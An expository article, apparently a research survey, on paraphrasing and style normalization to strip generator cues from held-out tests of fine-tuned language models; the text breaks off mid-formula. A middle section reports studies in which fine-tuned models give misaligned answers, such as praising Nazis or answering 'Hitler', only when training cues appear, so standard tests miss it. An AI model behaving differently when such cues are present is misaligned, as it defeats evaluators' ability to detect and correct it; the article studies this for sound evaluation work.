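# Paraphrasing and style normalization to remove source cues from held-out tests of language models

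## Held-out tests, dispositions and source cues

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Developers first train it on a very large body of documents, then train it further on a much smaller set of chosen examples. This second step, called fine-tuning, turns a general text predictor into an assistant with particular habits. Many of the examples are dialogues in which the assistant behaves as the developer wants.

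Another language model can write such dialogues far more cheaply than people can. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) put the cost of one synthetic (model-written) example for a helpfulness task at about one cent, against an estimated $1.30 for a human-written one. To make each synthetic example, they drew a random persona from a public collection and had a model, called the generator, write a user's opening message in that persona. The generator then built up a conversation of one to three turns and wrote two candidate final replies, and a second model chose between them. A single generator of modest size wrote all 105,005 helpfulness conversations, so any habits in its writing run through the entire dataset.

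Synthetic text can shape an assistant's character as well as its skills. *Open Character Training* (2025), for instance, used it to give three open-weights models 11 different personas. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic trained its assistant Claude on model-written advice conversations and on stories about well-behaved AI systems.

### Dispositions and how to test for them

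Training of this kind aims at a disposition, a tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A disposition differs from a capability, since an assistant may be able to find a mistake in its own arithmetic and still not report it. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) calls such tendencies propensities, measures them separately from capabilities, and reports that accounting for them modestly improves predictions of how models perform on tasks.

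Asking a model about its dispositions is a poor way to learn what they are. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) turned statements from psychological questionnaires into 2,262 scenarios in which a user seeks advice on a choice between two opposed courses of action. Models often endorsed thinking before acting when asked about the statement directly, but then recommended the impulsive course in the scenarios. Behaviour in scenarios is therefore better evidence, but the scenarios have to be written, in this case by a language model, with three human annotators checking each one. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) also supplies synthetic banks of test items. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) attributes most of the apparent differences in character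 between models to the instruments used to measure them.

The usual safeguard in machine learning is the held-out test, a set of items that the developer keeps out of training. A model that has merely memorised its training examples will fail on new ones. But items are always new in some particular respect. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) mixed an artificial task into a model's training, then tested the model on prompts with names absent from the task's training examples. At one mixing rate, the model got every item right with familiar names and 75.7% right with unfamiliar ones. This is useful evidence about new names, but not about new wording or new kinds of situation.

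### An invented example

Suppose a developer wants an assistant to report its own earlier errors before anyone asks. The developer prompts a generator for 2,000 dialogues. In each, the assistant makes a mistake while helping a user with a task at work, then points it out and corrects it a few turns later. The developer fine-tunes the assistant on these dialogues.

For the test, the developer uses the same generator to produce 200 more dialogues, checks that none repeats a training dialogue, and cuts each one off just before the admission. The user's last message does not mention the error. The assistant writes the next turn, and a grader records whether that turn reports the error. The assistant reported it in 20 of the 200 dialogues (10%) before fine-tuning and in 184 (92%) afterwards.

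This is a same-generator test, in which the model that wrote the training data also wrote the held-out items. The developer would like to interpret the 92% as disposition transfer, meaning that the trained disposition appears in situations unlike the training examples.

Real experiments come close to this set-up. Li, Phuong and Tan (2025), in *Spilling the Beans*, had GPT-4.1 write 385 school-level questions and fine-tuned the same model on 770 short dialogues about them. In each dialogue the assistant answers a question, rightly or wrongly, and when the user asks whether the answer was true, it replies truthfully. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a model to give, on request, an honest account of where its last answer fell short. In both cases the model admits the fault when asked. The invented assistant isn't asked, so something else in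 the dialogue has to prompt the admission, which could be the error or the familiar look of the text.

### Two explanations of a high score

The disposition explanation is that fine-tuning has made the assistant more inclined to report its errors wherever they occur. The resemblance explanation is that the assistant has learned only that an admission comes next in text of a certain kind. Both explanations predict 92% on the same-generator test.

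The problem is an old one in machine learning. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) illustrates it with a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, and in test pictures made the same way, the object's shape, the number of white pixels and the object's location are each enough to give the right answer. People go by shape, but a standard network learned to go by location. Exposing this requires test pictures in which location and shape give different answers, because both rules are right on any number of pictures like the training ones.

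Human authorship raises the same problem. Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019), in *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, studied datasets in which a few paid workers had written most of the questions. On one dataset, accuracy was up to 23 points lower when the test questions came from workers who had written none of the training questions. The researchers recommend using different writers for training and test questions. Whole datasets can also contain source cues. In *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a detector of malicious prompts scored 0.997 on held-out items from the datasets it had trained on and 0.912 on datasets it had never seen, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

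The two explanations lead to different predictions about how the error-reporting assistant will behave on naturally occurring text, such as logs of real working sessions with abrupt users, half-finished requests and unplanned mistakes. If the disposition explanation is right, the assistant should report most of the errors it can notice. If the resemblance explanation is right, the rate should fall back towards the original 10%, even for errors the assistant readily identifies when asked. The resemblance explanation also predicts that the assistant may confess to an error when given an error-free dialogue by the generator.

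A drop on natural text could simply mean that real errors are harder to spot. Geva and colleagues tested the same explanation for their results on unseen writers by moving a small share of a writer's questions from the test set into the training set. If the questions were inherently hard, this should have changed little, but on two of the three datasets accuracy on that writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points. On the third it barely changed, which suggests that those questions were inherently hard. The same check would work for the assistant and its session logs.

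The explanations are also compatible. The assistant may have acquired a real but weak tendency to report errors, which becomes much stronger when the text is written in the generator's style. A result from Kutasov and colleagues would fit this account. Training Claude on synthetic scenarios built like a particular safety test lowered the rate of misconduct on that test but not on broader, held-out measures. The scenarios resembled the test in plot and perhaps also in prose, so the result does not show which resemblance mattered. Finding out would require varying plot and prose separately.

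### Three levels of source cue

A source cue is any feature of a text that reveals who or what wrote it. A source classifier, a model trained to identify the author of a text, can measure these cues. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) trained one on responses from five chat models. It identified the right model for 97.1% of new responses, compared with 20% for random guessing. The classifier can use cues at three levels.

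The most visible source cue is format, such as headings, bullet points, bold type and the length of a turn. In the invented dialogues, the generator might put every user message into one tidy paragraph and every admission into a short list. Format carries less of the signal than one might expect. When Sun and colleagues instructed a group of four models to answer in plain text without lists or markup, a source classifier's accuracy on their answers fell from 96.3% to 91.4%.

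The next level down is wording and syntax. Generators tend to reuse certain openings, connectives and sentence shapes. For example, the assistant in the dialogues might begin each admission with "Before we go on, I should flag something". Sun and colleagues found that shuffling the words of each response into random order barely reduced the classifier's accuracy, which means that much of the signal comes from word choice alone.

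The deepest level is choice of content, meaning the situations, names and conflicts a generator tends to invent. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories by asking four current models for a story with no further instructions. At least one of eleven words appeared in 88.3% of the stories, and about half featured a lighthouse. The names differ sharply by model. "Elias" made up more than 10,000 of every million words in the stories by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and about 9 in those by Claude Haiku 4.5, while GPT-5.4-Mini showed a similar preference for "Mara", which Gemini almost never used. In 272,600 human-written stories from Reddit, "Elias" appeared about once per million words.

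Names are the easy part to change at this level, since swapping them leaves the plot intact. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports a naming procedure that removed up to 95% of the concentration of names across 20 models. Similarity between plots is harder to remove. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, compared whole narratives and found model-written stories consistently more alike than human ones. Telling the models what to avoid, or making their sampling more random, did little to reduce the similarity.

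The error-reporting dialogues would have their own recurring plot. Perhaps the user is nearly always an analyst with a deadline, and the mistake is a single misread figure that matters but has done no harm yet and can be corrected in one step. An assistant could learn to admit mistakes only in that situation.

### What rewriting can reach

To remove source cues, a rewriter (a model or a human editor) changes the wording of each test item and is meant to keep its content. Style normalization rewrites items from all sources into one common style. A fidelity check then tests whether each rewrite has kept the meaning and task of the original.

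The requirement of fidelity is also what limits the method. Write *c* for the content of an item and *f* for its form, that is, format and wording together. A generator *G* produces the item with probability

$$P_G(c, f) = P_G(c)\,P_G(f \mid c).$$

An ideal rewriter *R* keeps *c* and supplies a new form that depends on nothing else, so the rewritten items follow

$$P_G(c)\,P_R(f \mid c).$$

The rewriter has replaced the second factor and left the first as it was. Now let people write a comparison set *H*, and let the same rewriter normalize both sets. How strongly a rewritten item points to the generator as its source, and not to the people, depends on the ratio

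$$\frac{P_G(c)\,P_R(f \mid c)}{P_H(c)\,P_R(f \mid c)} = \frac{P_G(c)}{P_H(c)}.$$

Rewriting removes differences in form between the generator's dialogues and the human writers', but leaves differences in content. If the generator uses the plot about the analyst with the misread figure a hundred times as often as people do, a rewritten dialogue with that plot is still a hundred times as probable under the generator as under the human writers. A rewriter could remove the plot only by replacing it with another, which would create a new test item with a new error to report, and the fidelity check should reject it.

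Actual rewriters do less well than the ideal one. They may keep some of the original phrasing, and form and content are not sharply separate, because the amount and order of detail in a passage belong partly to both. A source cue that remains after rewriting, at any level, is a residual cue. Sun and colleagues could still identify the source of most texts after another model had rephrased them.

In the formula, the rewriter's form replaces the generator's form, and it has its own patterns. A rewriter artifact is a feature that the rewriter adds or a change of content that it causes. For example, the rewriter might turn a user's irritable message into a polite one, or state the assistant's mistake so plainly that nobody could overlook it.

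Suppose the developer has the 200 test dialogues rewritten and the assistant's score stays at 92%. The assistant evidently does not depend on the generator's phrasing, but it may still depend on the generator's plots, so it is still unclear whether rewriting can isolate disposition transfer. If the score instead falls to 60%, the 32-point drop may reflect how much the assistant relied on source cues, or it may reflect damage that the rewriter did to the items. The developer therefore has to determine whether rewriting introduces artifacts of its own before interpreting the drop.

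## Evidence that models respond to the source of a text

The resemblance explanation assumes that fine-tuning can tie a behaviour to incidental features of the training text. This has many chances to happen because developers usually build fine-tuning data from separate datasets, each meant to teach one behaviour and each with its own layout and phrasing. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models learn these accidental pairings of style and behaviour along with the intended behaviours.

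One example comes from Tülu 3, an assistant from the research institute Ai2, which has released all of its training data. A dataset called coconot supplies about 11,000 prompts that teach the model to challenge users' mistakes. About 250 of them ask when someone invented something they did not invent, such as when James Watt invented the airplane, and the training answers deny the premise. After training, Tülu 3 also denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. It had learned to deny the premise of such questions even when it was true.

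### Finding and tracing accidental triggers

To search for such cases, Murray and colleagues built a tool called SURF, which needs only the ability to send prompts to a model and read the replies. The user describes an unwanted behaviour, such as contradicting somebody who is right. SURF works from a long list of short descriptions of prompts ("the query is in Russian" would be one), which the researchers extracted from Tülu 3's training prompts. In each round it picks up to five descriptions at a time, and a language model writes a prompt that fits them all, typically for 360 prompts a round. The model under test answers, and a judge, also a language model, scores each answer from 0 to 100 for how badly it shows the unwanted behaviour. SURF keeps the highest-scoring prompts so far in a set *B* and gives each description *a* the weight

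$$w(a)=\sum_{j\in B} s_j\,\mathbf{1}[a\in A_j],$$

where $s_j$ is the score of prompt *j*, $A_j$ is the set of descriptions behind it, and the last factor is 1 if *a* is among them and 0 otherwise. Descriptions that recur in the worst cases come up more often in the next round, so the search closes in on the features that set the behaviour off.

SURF found misplaced behaviour in every model that the researchers tried, but at very different rates. Of the 75 prompts it returned for wrongful contradiction, 85% produced the fault in Tülu 3, 52% in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 9% in Claude Opus 4.5. Because SURF searches for the worst cases, these percentages don't estimate how often ordinary users would meet the fault. Murray and colleagues also reworded each of the top 45 prompts from nine searches in 20 ways, keeping the substance, and sampled 100 answers to each version. The average failure rate was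 generally in the tens of percent, and the rewording lowered it only slightly.

A small change in wording can reverse a model's answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered no in all 20 trials of "Is 2+5=7?" and all 20 of "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never answered no to "Is it true that 2+5=7?" The researchers found no clear pattern of syntax or format behind the difference. Rewriting the second question as the third would pass any reasonable fidelity check, but it would raise the model's score from 0 to 100% correct. Faithful rewriting can therefore change a score substantially for reasons that nobody has connected to the source of the text.

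Murray and colleagues built a second tool, TURF, to trace faults to their source, and applied it to Tülu 3. A language model writes ten short descriptions of every prompt in the training data and ten of every response, and TURF groups similar prompt descriptions into 25,000 clusters. Given a faulty answer, TURF selects the features that make it faulty, finds the 1,000 most similar response descriptions in the training data, and counts which kinds of prompt went with them. The likely trigger is the feature of the user's prompt with the highest count. For instance, when a prompt uses formal language, Tülu 3 sometimes writes unrequested code. For this fault, elaborate vocabulary had a count of 831 out of 1,000. The word "elucidate" appears about 2,000 times in the training data, 85% of them in a single coding dataset.

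Counts like these are correlations. A more direct check is to add the suspected trigger to test items that lack it and measure

$$\Delta = P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{item with the feature}) - P(\text{behaviour}\mid\text{same item without it}).$$

Murray and colleagues added LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics, to ordinary mathematics problems without changing what the problems asked. Tülu 3 then called a Python package for algebra 50% more often, and its accuracy fell. In one of Tülu 3's mathematics datasets, 23% of the prompts contain LaTeX, compared with 0.07% in its other mathematics data, and 65% of the responses call the package. Tülu 3 can't run the package, so it makes up the output.

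A similar experiment controlled for the possibility that the new format simply made the questions harder. Some of Tülu 3's training tasks involve extracting a fact from a passage, with headings such as "Context:" and a one-word answer. The researchers reformatted 1,500 logical reasoning questions to look like these tasks, without asking for short answers. Tülu 3's responses became 70% shorter on average, often a single word with no working, and its accuracy dropped by 14%. Qwen2-7B, which was trained on different data, changed little in either respect, so the drop reflects what Tülu 3 had learned to do with text in that format.

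### Changing the training data

Retraining gives the strongest evidence of cause. Murray and colleagues trained versions of the model with different amounts of the invention data. Removing examples that reject false inventions made the model less likely to reject true ones, and so did adding examples that accept true ones. Leaving out coconot made the model generally less likely to contradict people, which suggests that the datasets interact. Every version still rejected over 90% of false inventions, so retraining could weaken the model's dependence on question form while keeping the behavior the developers wanted.

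Over 100,000 of Tülu 3's training examples pair a two-part mathematics problem with an answer containing the words "I hope it is correct", and the finished model repeats the phrase when given such a problem. Versions trained on the same data without the phrase never produced it.

Removing the responsible data does not always work this well. *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes an experiment on a cheaply fine-tuned version of the open model OLMo-3. The researchers scored training examples by how much each seemed to contribute to a behaviour, deleted the top scorers and retrained, but the behaviours remained. Perhaps many examples each taught the behaviour a little, whereas the 250 invention questions form a compact group that is easy to recognise. The error-reporting assistant would be closer to the OLMo-3 case, since all 2,000 of its training dialogues come from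 one generator.

Larger models and further training do not reliably solve the problem either. Tülu 3 comes in versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, all fine-tuned on the same examples. All three learned the accidental pairings, and the smallest followed them most consistently. Later rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for good answers, strengthened some pairings and weakened others.

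Surrounding text had a clearer effect. Placing a few example exchanges before an invention question made wrongful denials less common, even when the examples were denials. Murray and colleagues studied single questions and answers, so a trigger that looks strong in their tests might be weaker several turns into a conversation like the error-reporting dialogues. They traced triggers to datasets and did not compare authors. Their results show that models act on incidental features of training text, but not how often a generator's personal style is one of those features.

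### Dispositions that appear only with the right cue

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on cues in emergent misalignment, a much broader change of character than contradicting people too readily. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in unrelated conversations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code without warning the user may praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

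Developers can mix harmless examples in with the bad ones, fine-tune on harmless examples afterwards, or change the training prompts so that the bad behaviour looks acceptable. Models trained in these ways do well on standard test questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?" Dubiński and colleagues added cues from the training data to the questions and counted the misaligned answers again.

| Fine-tuning data | Model | Cue in the test | Misaligned answers without cue | Misaligned answers with cue |
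|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | GPT-4o | Instruction to answer inside a Python string | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | GPT-4o | Same instruction | Near zero | 0.41% |
| Insecure code, with prompts asking for it as teaching material | GPT-4.1 | Note that the answer is for a class | Near zero | 7.1% |
| 20% poisonous fish recipes, 80% safe recipes without fish | GPT-4o | Question about fishing, seafood or the sea | 0% | 1.4% to 8.7% on three selected questions |

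The cues alone do not cause misaligned answers. GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without the note about a class. The strength of the effect depends heavily on the model and the data. GPT-4o fine-tuned on the same teaching examples as GPT-4.1 gave only 0.3% misaligned answers with the note, and 10,000 harmless chats nearly eliminated the effect of the Python instruction.

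Rewriting every test prompt into plain prose would remove the Python string, which is a format cue, but would leave mentions of fish and the sea, which are content. A model that had learned to misbehave in response to that subject would therefore still do so.

A model can respond to the wording of an instruction even when its meaning is the opposite of what the model saw in training. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on data that included 90 answers fitting Adolf Hitler's biography, with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" in every training example. They then asked the models their name, in the unusual answer format used in the 90 examples. The models nearly always answered "Hitler" with the instruction and almost never without it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also produced the answer at a substantial rate, presumably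 because it shares words with the original. But the results varied widely between training runs, and models trained with a different instruction responded only to close copies of it.

The source of the training text also affected the results. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions, using training prompts that included an instruction to do so. They then placed the same instruction before the standard test questions. About 12% of the answers were misaligned when GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with about 22% when another model, Qwen3-32B, had written them. Training on self-written text also reduced misalignment in DeepSeek-V3.1, but not in Qwen3-32B.

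Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial. They also studied a bad disposition that a test without cues fails to reveal, whereas the developer of the error-reporting assistant has to worry about a test full of cues that makes a good disposition look stronger than it is. *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results*, a forum post that repeats and extends seven earlier experiments, suggests that harmless traits can depend on cues in the same way. In its experiments, models learned traits such as answering in French or in a poetic style, and every training prompt contained a fixed sentence. In some runs the sentence was an irrelevant statement of fact. When the models were tested without the sentence, some of the traits were weaker or had disappeared.

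In other runs, the fixed sentence asked for the trait that the researchers wanted the model to show only on request. Replacing that sentence with thousands of rephrasings usually restored much of the other, wanted trait, but in most set-ups it also strengthened the unwanted one. A model is evidently less likely to tie a trait to one wording if the wording keeps changing. In one exception, where the researchers taught models to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters, irrelevant sentences made the traits carry over better to other conversations. Because each data point comes from a single training run and the models were fairly weak, the post's results give little idea of the usual size of the effect.

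### Tests that favour the model that wrote them

Text from a particular source might also suit a model that wasn't specially trained on it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) tested whether models score better on tests they wrote. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts for every pair of languages in the study, and all three models then translated all the texts. The main results are for translation into English from Bemba, Kurdish, Aymara and Luo, which are low-resource languages, so models have had comparatively little text to learn from.

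For each text, the researchers ranked the three translations from best (1) to worst (3). Let $\theta_{i,o}$ be the average rank of model *i* on the test that model *o* supplied, and *M* the set of models. The self-bias of model *i* is

$$\mathrm{bias}_i=\theta_{i,i}-\frac{1}{|M|-1}\sum_{o\neq i}\theta_{i,o}.$$

Self-bias is a model's average rank on its own test minus the mean of its average ranks on its peers' tests, so a negative value means that the model ranks better on its own test. On the Bemba texts, Claude's average rank out of three was 1.17 on its own test, 1.64 on Gemini's and 1.93 on GPT-4.1's. Its self-bias was therefore 1.17 − (1.64 + 1.93)/2, or about −0.62.

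In this example Claude both wrote the texts and graded the translations, and either role could have biased the results in its favour. Xu and colleagues measured the two biases separately. To measure bias from the texts, they had an independent scoring model, MetricX-QE, grade the translations. To measure bias from grading, they had each language model grade translations of human-written texts. The table gives the averages over the four languages.

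| Role of the model | Gemini | GPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes the texts | −0.124 | −0.239 | −0.093 |
| Grades translations of human-written texts | −0.302 | −0.443 | −0.303 |
| Writes the texts and grades the translations | −0.261 | −0.294 | −0.550 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that the two biases compound. This is plausible for Claude, but Gemini and GPT-4.1 showed more bias when they only graded than when they also wrote the test. The researchers caution that the grading-only results come from different texts, so they are not directly comparable with the others. Even so, a developer who uses one model to write a test and grade the answers has reason to worry about bias in the grading as well, and rewriting the test items may not remove it.

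The bias from the texts alone is small, between a tenth and a quarter of a place, and the statistical support for it is mixed. The significance test reported with the three averages shows that bias was greater when the models also graded, but not that the averages differ from zero. In another test, Gemini and GPT-4.1 had significantly more test-set bias on texts in the low-resource languages than on texts in English, but Claude did not. The evidence that writing the test helps a model is therefore reasonably good for Gemini and GPT-4.1 and weak for Claude.

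Some of the advantage comes from the choice of content. In the main experiment, the models wrote a reference translation with each text, which apparently led them to choose texts they could translate. When Gemini didn't have to write a reference, it produced harder texts in Bemba, with a MetricX score of 8.49, compared with 2.73 for the texts with references (lower is better). But self-bias persisted when the models wrote only the source texts, so Xu and colleagues looked for habits in the writing itself.

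They measured these habits with chrF, a score for how many short sequences of characters two texts have in common. For a text *s* by one model, they took the five highest chrF scores between *s* and the texts of model *B*, leaving out *s* itself if *B* had written it, and averaged them:

$$\mathrm{chrF@5}(s,B)=\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathrm{chrF}_k(s,B).$$

Averaging again over all the first model's texts gives the similarity between the two models' writing. GPT-4.1's Bemba texts scored 37.8 against one another and about 32 against those of the other two models, even though the prompts called for many topics and styles. Gemini's and Claude's texts were also most similar to other texts by the same model. In English, this pattern was absent or much weaker.

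Xu and colleagues then selected the 50 texts by each model that were most similar to its other texts, and the 50 that were least similar. When MetricX graded the translations, self-bias was significantly weaker on the least similar texts for all three models. It was −0.240 on the most similar texts and −0.170 on the least similar for Gemini, −0.296 and −0.195 for GPT-4.1, and −0.205 and 0.045 for Claude. When the models also did the grading, the difference was not significant for GPT-4.1.

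One reason for the advantage may be specific to low-resource languages. About 22% of Gemini's texts in Aymara and Bemba broke down into long repetitions of the same words, and Gemini was better than its rivals at translating its own broken texts into something readable. An English dialogue by a current model is unlikely to contain such repetition. Such repetition can't fully explain the advantage, because none of Claude's texts broke down, and Claude's bias changed the most when the texts became more varied.

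The results for English are less worrying. Test-set bias was close to zero for all three models when they wrote English texts for translation into Bemba and Aymara. Xu and colleagues also had the models write open-ended chatbot questions and grade the answers, and report that self-bias nearly vanished in English and Korean. That is true of Gemini and Claude, but GPT-4.1 had a bias of about −0.2 in English, Korean and Bemba. This bias may have come entirely from its grading rather than its questions.

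Sun and colleagues showed that a source classifier can easily tell models apart in English, so a model's recognisable style evidently need not give it much of an advantage. But the models that Xu and colleagues tested had not been fine-tuned on one another's test texts or on similar ones, whereas the error-reporting assistant has had such fine-tuning on 2,000 dialogues. Xu and colleagues also measured the quality of translations and answers, and their experiments do not address whether a generator's style makes a trained disposition more likely to appear.

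They propose paraphrasing the generated texts with a different model to remove model-specific patterns, but they did not try it, and they warn that the second model may introduce its own biases. Yuan and colleagues (2025) propose other remedies in *Silencer*, for tasks with checkable answers such as mathematics. Selecting the most varied texts alters none of them, so it avoids the risk of bias from a rewriter, but the selected texts are still in the generator's words.

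## How items are rewritten and checked for meaning

To rewrite a test, developers must choose a rewriter, decide what has to stay the same, rewrite the items, check the results, discard or repair the failures, and record what they lost.

The generator is a poor choice of rewriter because it will put back much of the style the developer wanted to remove. A rewriter closely related to the model under test may produce wording that suits that model. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a benchmark of filters that detect harmful text, therefore used rewriters from outside the set of filters being tested. Human editors can also rewrite items, but they have their own writing habits.

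The details a rewrite must preserve depend on what the test measures. In a mathematics problem, they are the numbers, the relations between them and the quantity asked for. The error-reporting dialogues have more details to preserve. Suppose an analyst named Priya pastes in a sales table and asks for a summary for the board. The table lists revenue in the north as $4.2 million, but the assistant writes $2.4 million in its summary. Priya doesn't notice, thanks the assistant and asks for a headline and a chart. A rewrite has to keep both figures, who wrote each one, that nobody has mentioned the mismatch, the time left before the board sees it, and how awkward it would be to admit the mistake. It also has to reword the assistant's earlier turns, because the generator wrote those too.

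### Five grades of rewriting

Rewriting can be light or heavy. The table shows what five grades of it might do to Priya's last message.

| Grade | Priya's last message |
|---|---|
| Original | **Next steps:** Thank you, this is incredibly helpful! Before I send it to the board at 5 p.m., could you please: • draft a headline for the slide • suggest a suitable chart |
| Format stripped | Next steps: Thank you, this is incredibly helpful! Before I send it to the board at 5 p.m., could you please draft a headline for the slide and suggest a suitable chart? |
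| Round-trip translation | Next steps: Many thanks, that is extremely helpful! Could you please write a heading for the slide and propose a suitable diagram before I send it to the board at 5 p.m.? |
| Sentence paraphrase | Next up: Thanks, this helps me enormously! I'm sending it to the board at 5 p.m., so could you first write a slide headline and recommend a chart that fits? |
| Full paraphrase | The board gets this from me at 5 p.m., and the slide still needs a headline and a chart. What would you use? You've been an incredible help. |
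| Fixed register | sending to board at 5pm. need slide headline + chart idea. huge help, thanks |

Stripping the format removes bold type and bullets but leaves every word in place. Round-trip translation puts the text into another language and back, which changes many words but tends to keep the structure. It can also shift the meaning slightly, as when "chart" becomes "diagram". Sentence paraphrase replaces more of the wording, but it works on one sentence at a time, so a message that gives thanks, then a deadline, then a request keeps that order. A full paraphrase may reorder and merge sentences across the whole message.

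The last grade rewrites every item in one register the developer described in advance, in this case terse workplace chat. This is style normalization if the developer rewrites human-written items the same way.

Heavier grades of rewriting remove more of the generator's form but have more chances to alter the content. Priya's thanks are warm in the original and perfunctory in the last version, and this change may make the mistake easier to admit. All the grades keep the same plot, including the analyst, the deadline and the single misread figure.

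### An early form of style normalization

*Reformulating Unsupervised Style Transfer as Paraphrase Generation* (2020) introduced STRAP, a method that paraphrases a sentence to remove its style before adding another. Its researchers first trained a paraphraser on pairs of sentences with the same meaning, made by translation and heavily filtered to keep pairs whose wording differed a good deal. They then paraphrased sentences in one style, such as Shakespeare's, and trained a second model to recover the originals from the paraphrases. To turn a tweet into Shakespeare, STRAP paraphrases the tweet and gives the result to the model trained on Shakespeare.

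The method works only if the paraphrase removes most of the tweet's style. When the researchers skipped the paraphrase in a test of converting sentences between formal and informal styles, the share of outputs that a classifier accepted as the target style fell from 67.7% to 27.5%.

They also measured how much style the paraphraser removed. A classifier trained on 11 kinds of text, including tweets, song lyrics and the Bible, correctly classified 88.9% of new sentences. Paraphrasing the sentences reduced its accuracy to 42.5%. But when the researchers retrained the classifier on paraphrased sentences, its accuracy rose to 65.8%, so paraphrasing had left many cues that the first classifier didn't use. Some of those cues probably came from content rather than style, since tweets and the Bible are about different things.

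The paraphraser made mistakes that matter for testing. It shortened a sentence about a machine made of "little straws of carbon" to one about a machine made of straw, and it treated "importuned" as if it meant "imported".

STRAP's researchers also showed that averages can hide such failures. They built a deliberately useless system that either copied its input, which preserves the meaning but not the target style, or returned a random sentence in the target style, which does the opposite. On the formality task, a combined score based on its average style accuracy, similarity and fluency was 58.9, slightly above the 58.7 and 58.5 of two published systems. The researchers proposed multiplying the three scores for each sentence *x* before averaging over the test set *X*:

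$$J=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\mathrm{ACC}(x)\,\mathrm{SIM}(x)\,\mathrm{FL}(x).$$

ACC is 1 if the sentence has the target style and 0 otherwise, SIM measures how much of the meaning remains, and FL is 1 if the sentence is fluent and 0 otherwise. On a scale from 0 to 100, the useless system scored 7.3, the two published systems about 20 and STRAP 45.5. Likewise, the developer of a rewritten test needs to know that each item has new wording and the same meaning, which good averages for wording and meaning don't establish.

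### What counts as the same meaning

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as pieces of language that have the same meaning but can use different words and structures. His examples show that small edits can change the meaning. Removing "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. "I went to the party" and "I'll go to the party" differ only in tense, but they describe different situations. "My dog is sick" can usually replace "My chihuahua is sick", but the same substitution fails in a sentence about someone disliking chihuahuas, because that person may like other dogs.

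Tense matters in Priya's dialogue as well. If "before I send it" becomes "now that I've sent it", the assistant can no longer stop the error from reaching the board. Wahle argues for identifying the kinds of change that a paraphrase makes, because a single yes-or-no judgment doesn't show them. A developer could then allow some kinds, such as synonyms, and forbid others, such as changes of tense.

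### Embedding similarity

The cheapest fidelity check uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a long list of numbers in such a way that similar texts get similar lists. For two texts with lists *u* and *v*, the usual score is their cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. The developer picks a threshold and keeps the rewrites that score above it.

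Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, audited a check of this kind in a working system, where it was used to detect rewritten instructions that had drifted from the original. It missed all 56 rewrites whose meaning had been deliberately changed. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and scored 0.96, far above the threshold of 0.60. A higher threshold would not have helped much, because the altered rewrites scored between 0.83 and 1.00 and the faithful ones between 0.87 and 0.99. The check did worst when "must" had become "should" or a quantity had changed.

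Reversing an instruction takes one or two words, while restating it faithfully can replace nearly all of them. In the texts that Frias wrote for the audit, reversals shared about 72% of their vocabulary with the original, and full restatements shared about 6%. Similarity scores depend heavily on this overlap, so a reversal can score higher than a faithful rewrite. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives an example in which a harmless edit to a long sentence about research grants had a similarity of 0.96 to the original, while inserting "not" gave 0.98.

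The audit covered one deployed system and small sets of texts with a single annotator. It also found that the better embedding models could distinguish reversals from paraphrases fairly well when both shared the same number of words with the original. But real rewrites vary in how many words they share, and no single threshold worked across that range.

*Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) lists negation, swapping subject and object, and attaching a description to the wrong noun as small edits with a large effect on meaning. *Sentence Smith* (2025) makes such edits to test embedding models, by altering a graph of the sentence's meaning. A developer could make similar edits to a few dozen test items, for example by changing who made the mistake from the assistant to Priya, and count how many of the altered versions the fidelity check catches.

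### Exact matching of numbers

In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied whether models reach the answer to a school mathematics problem before writing out their reasoning. Since a model might remember the answer, they had Gemini 2.5 Flash paraphrase the problems in all 11 languages of the study. They instructed it to vary the wording and reorder sentences, but to keep every number and formula unchanged, ask for the same final quantity, and add or remove no facts, units or constraints. A computer program can check exactly whether the numbers are unchanged.

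A program then extracted the numbers from the original *x* and the paraphrase *x′* and accepted the paraphrase only if

$$N(x')=N(x),$$

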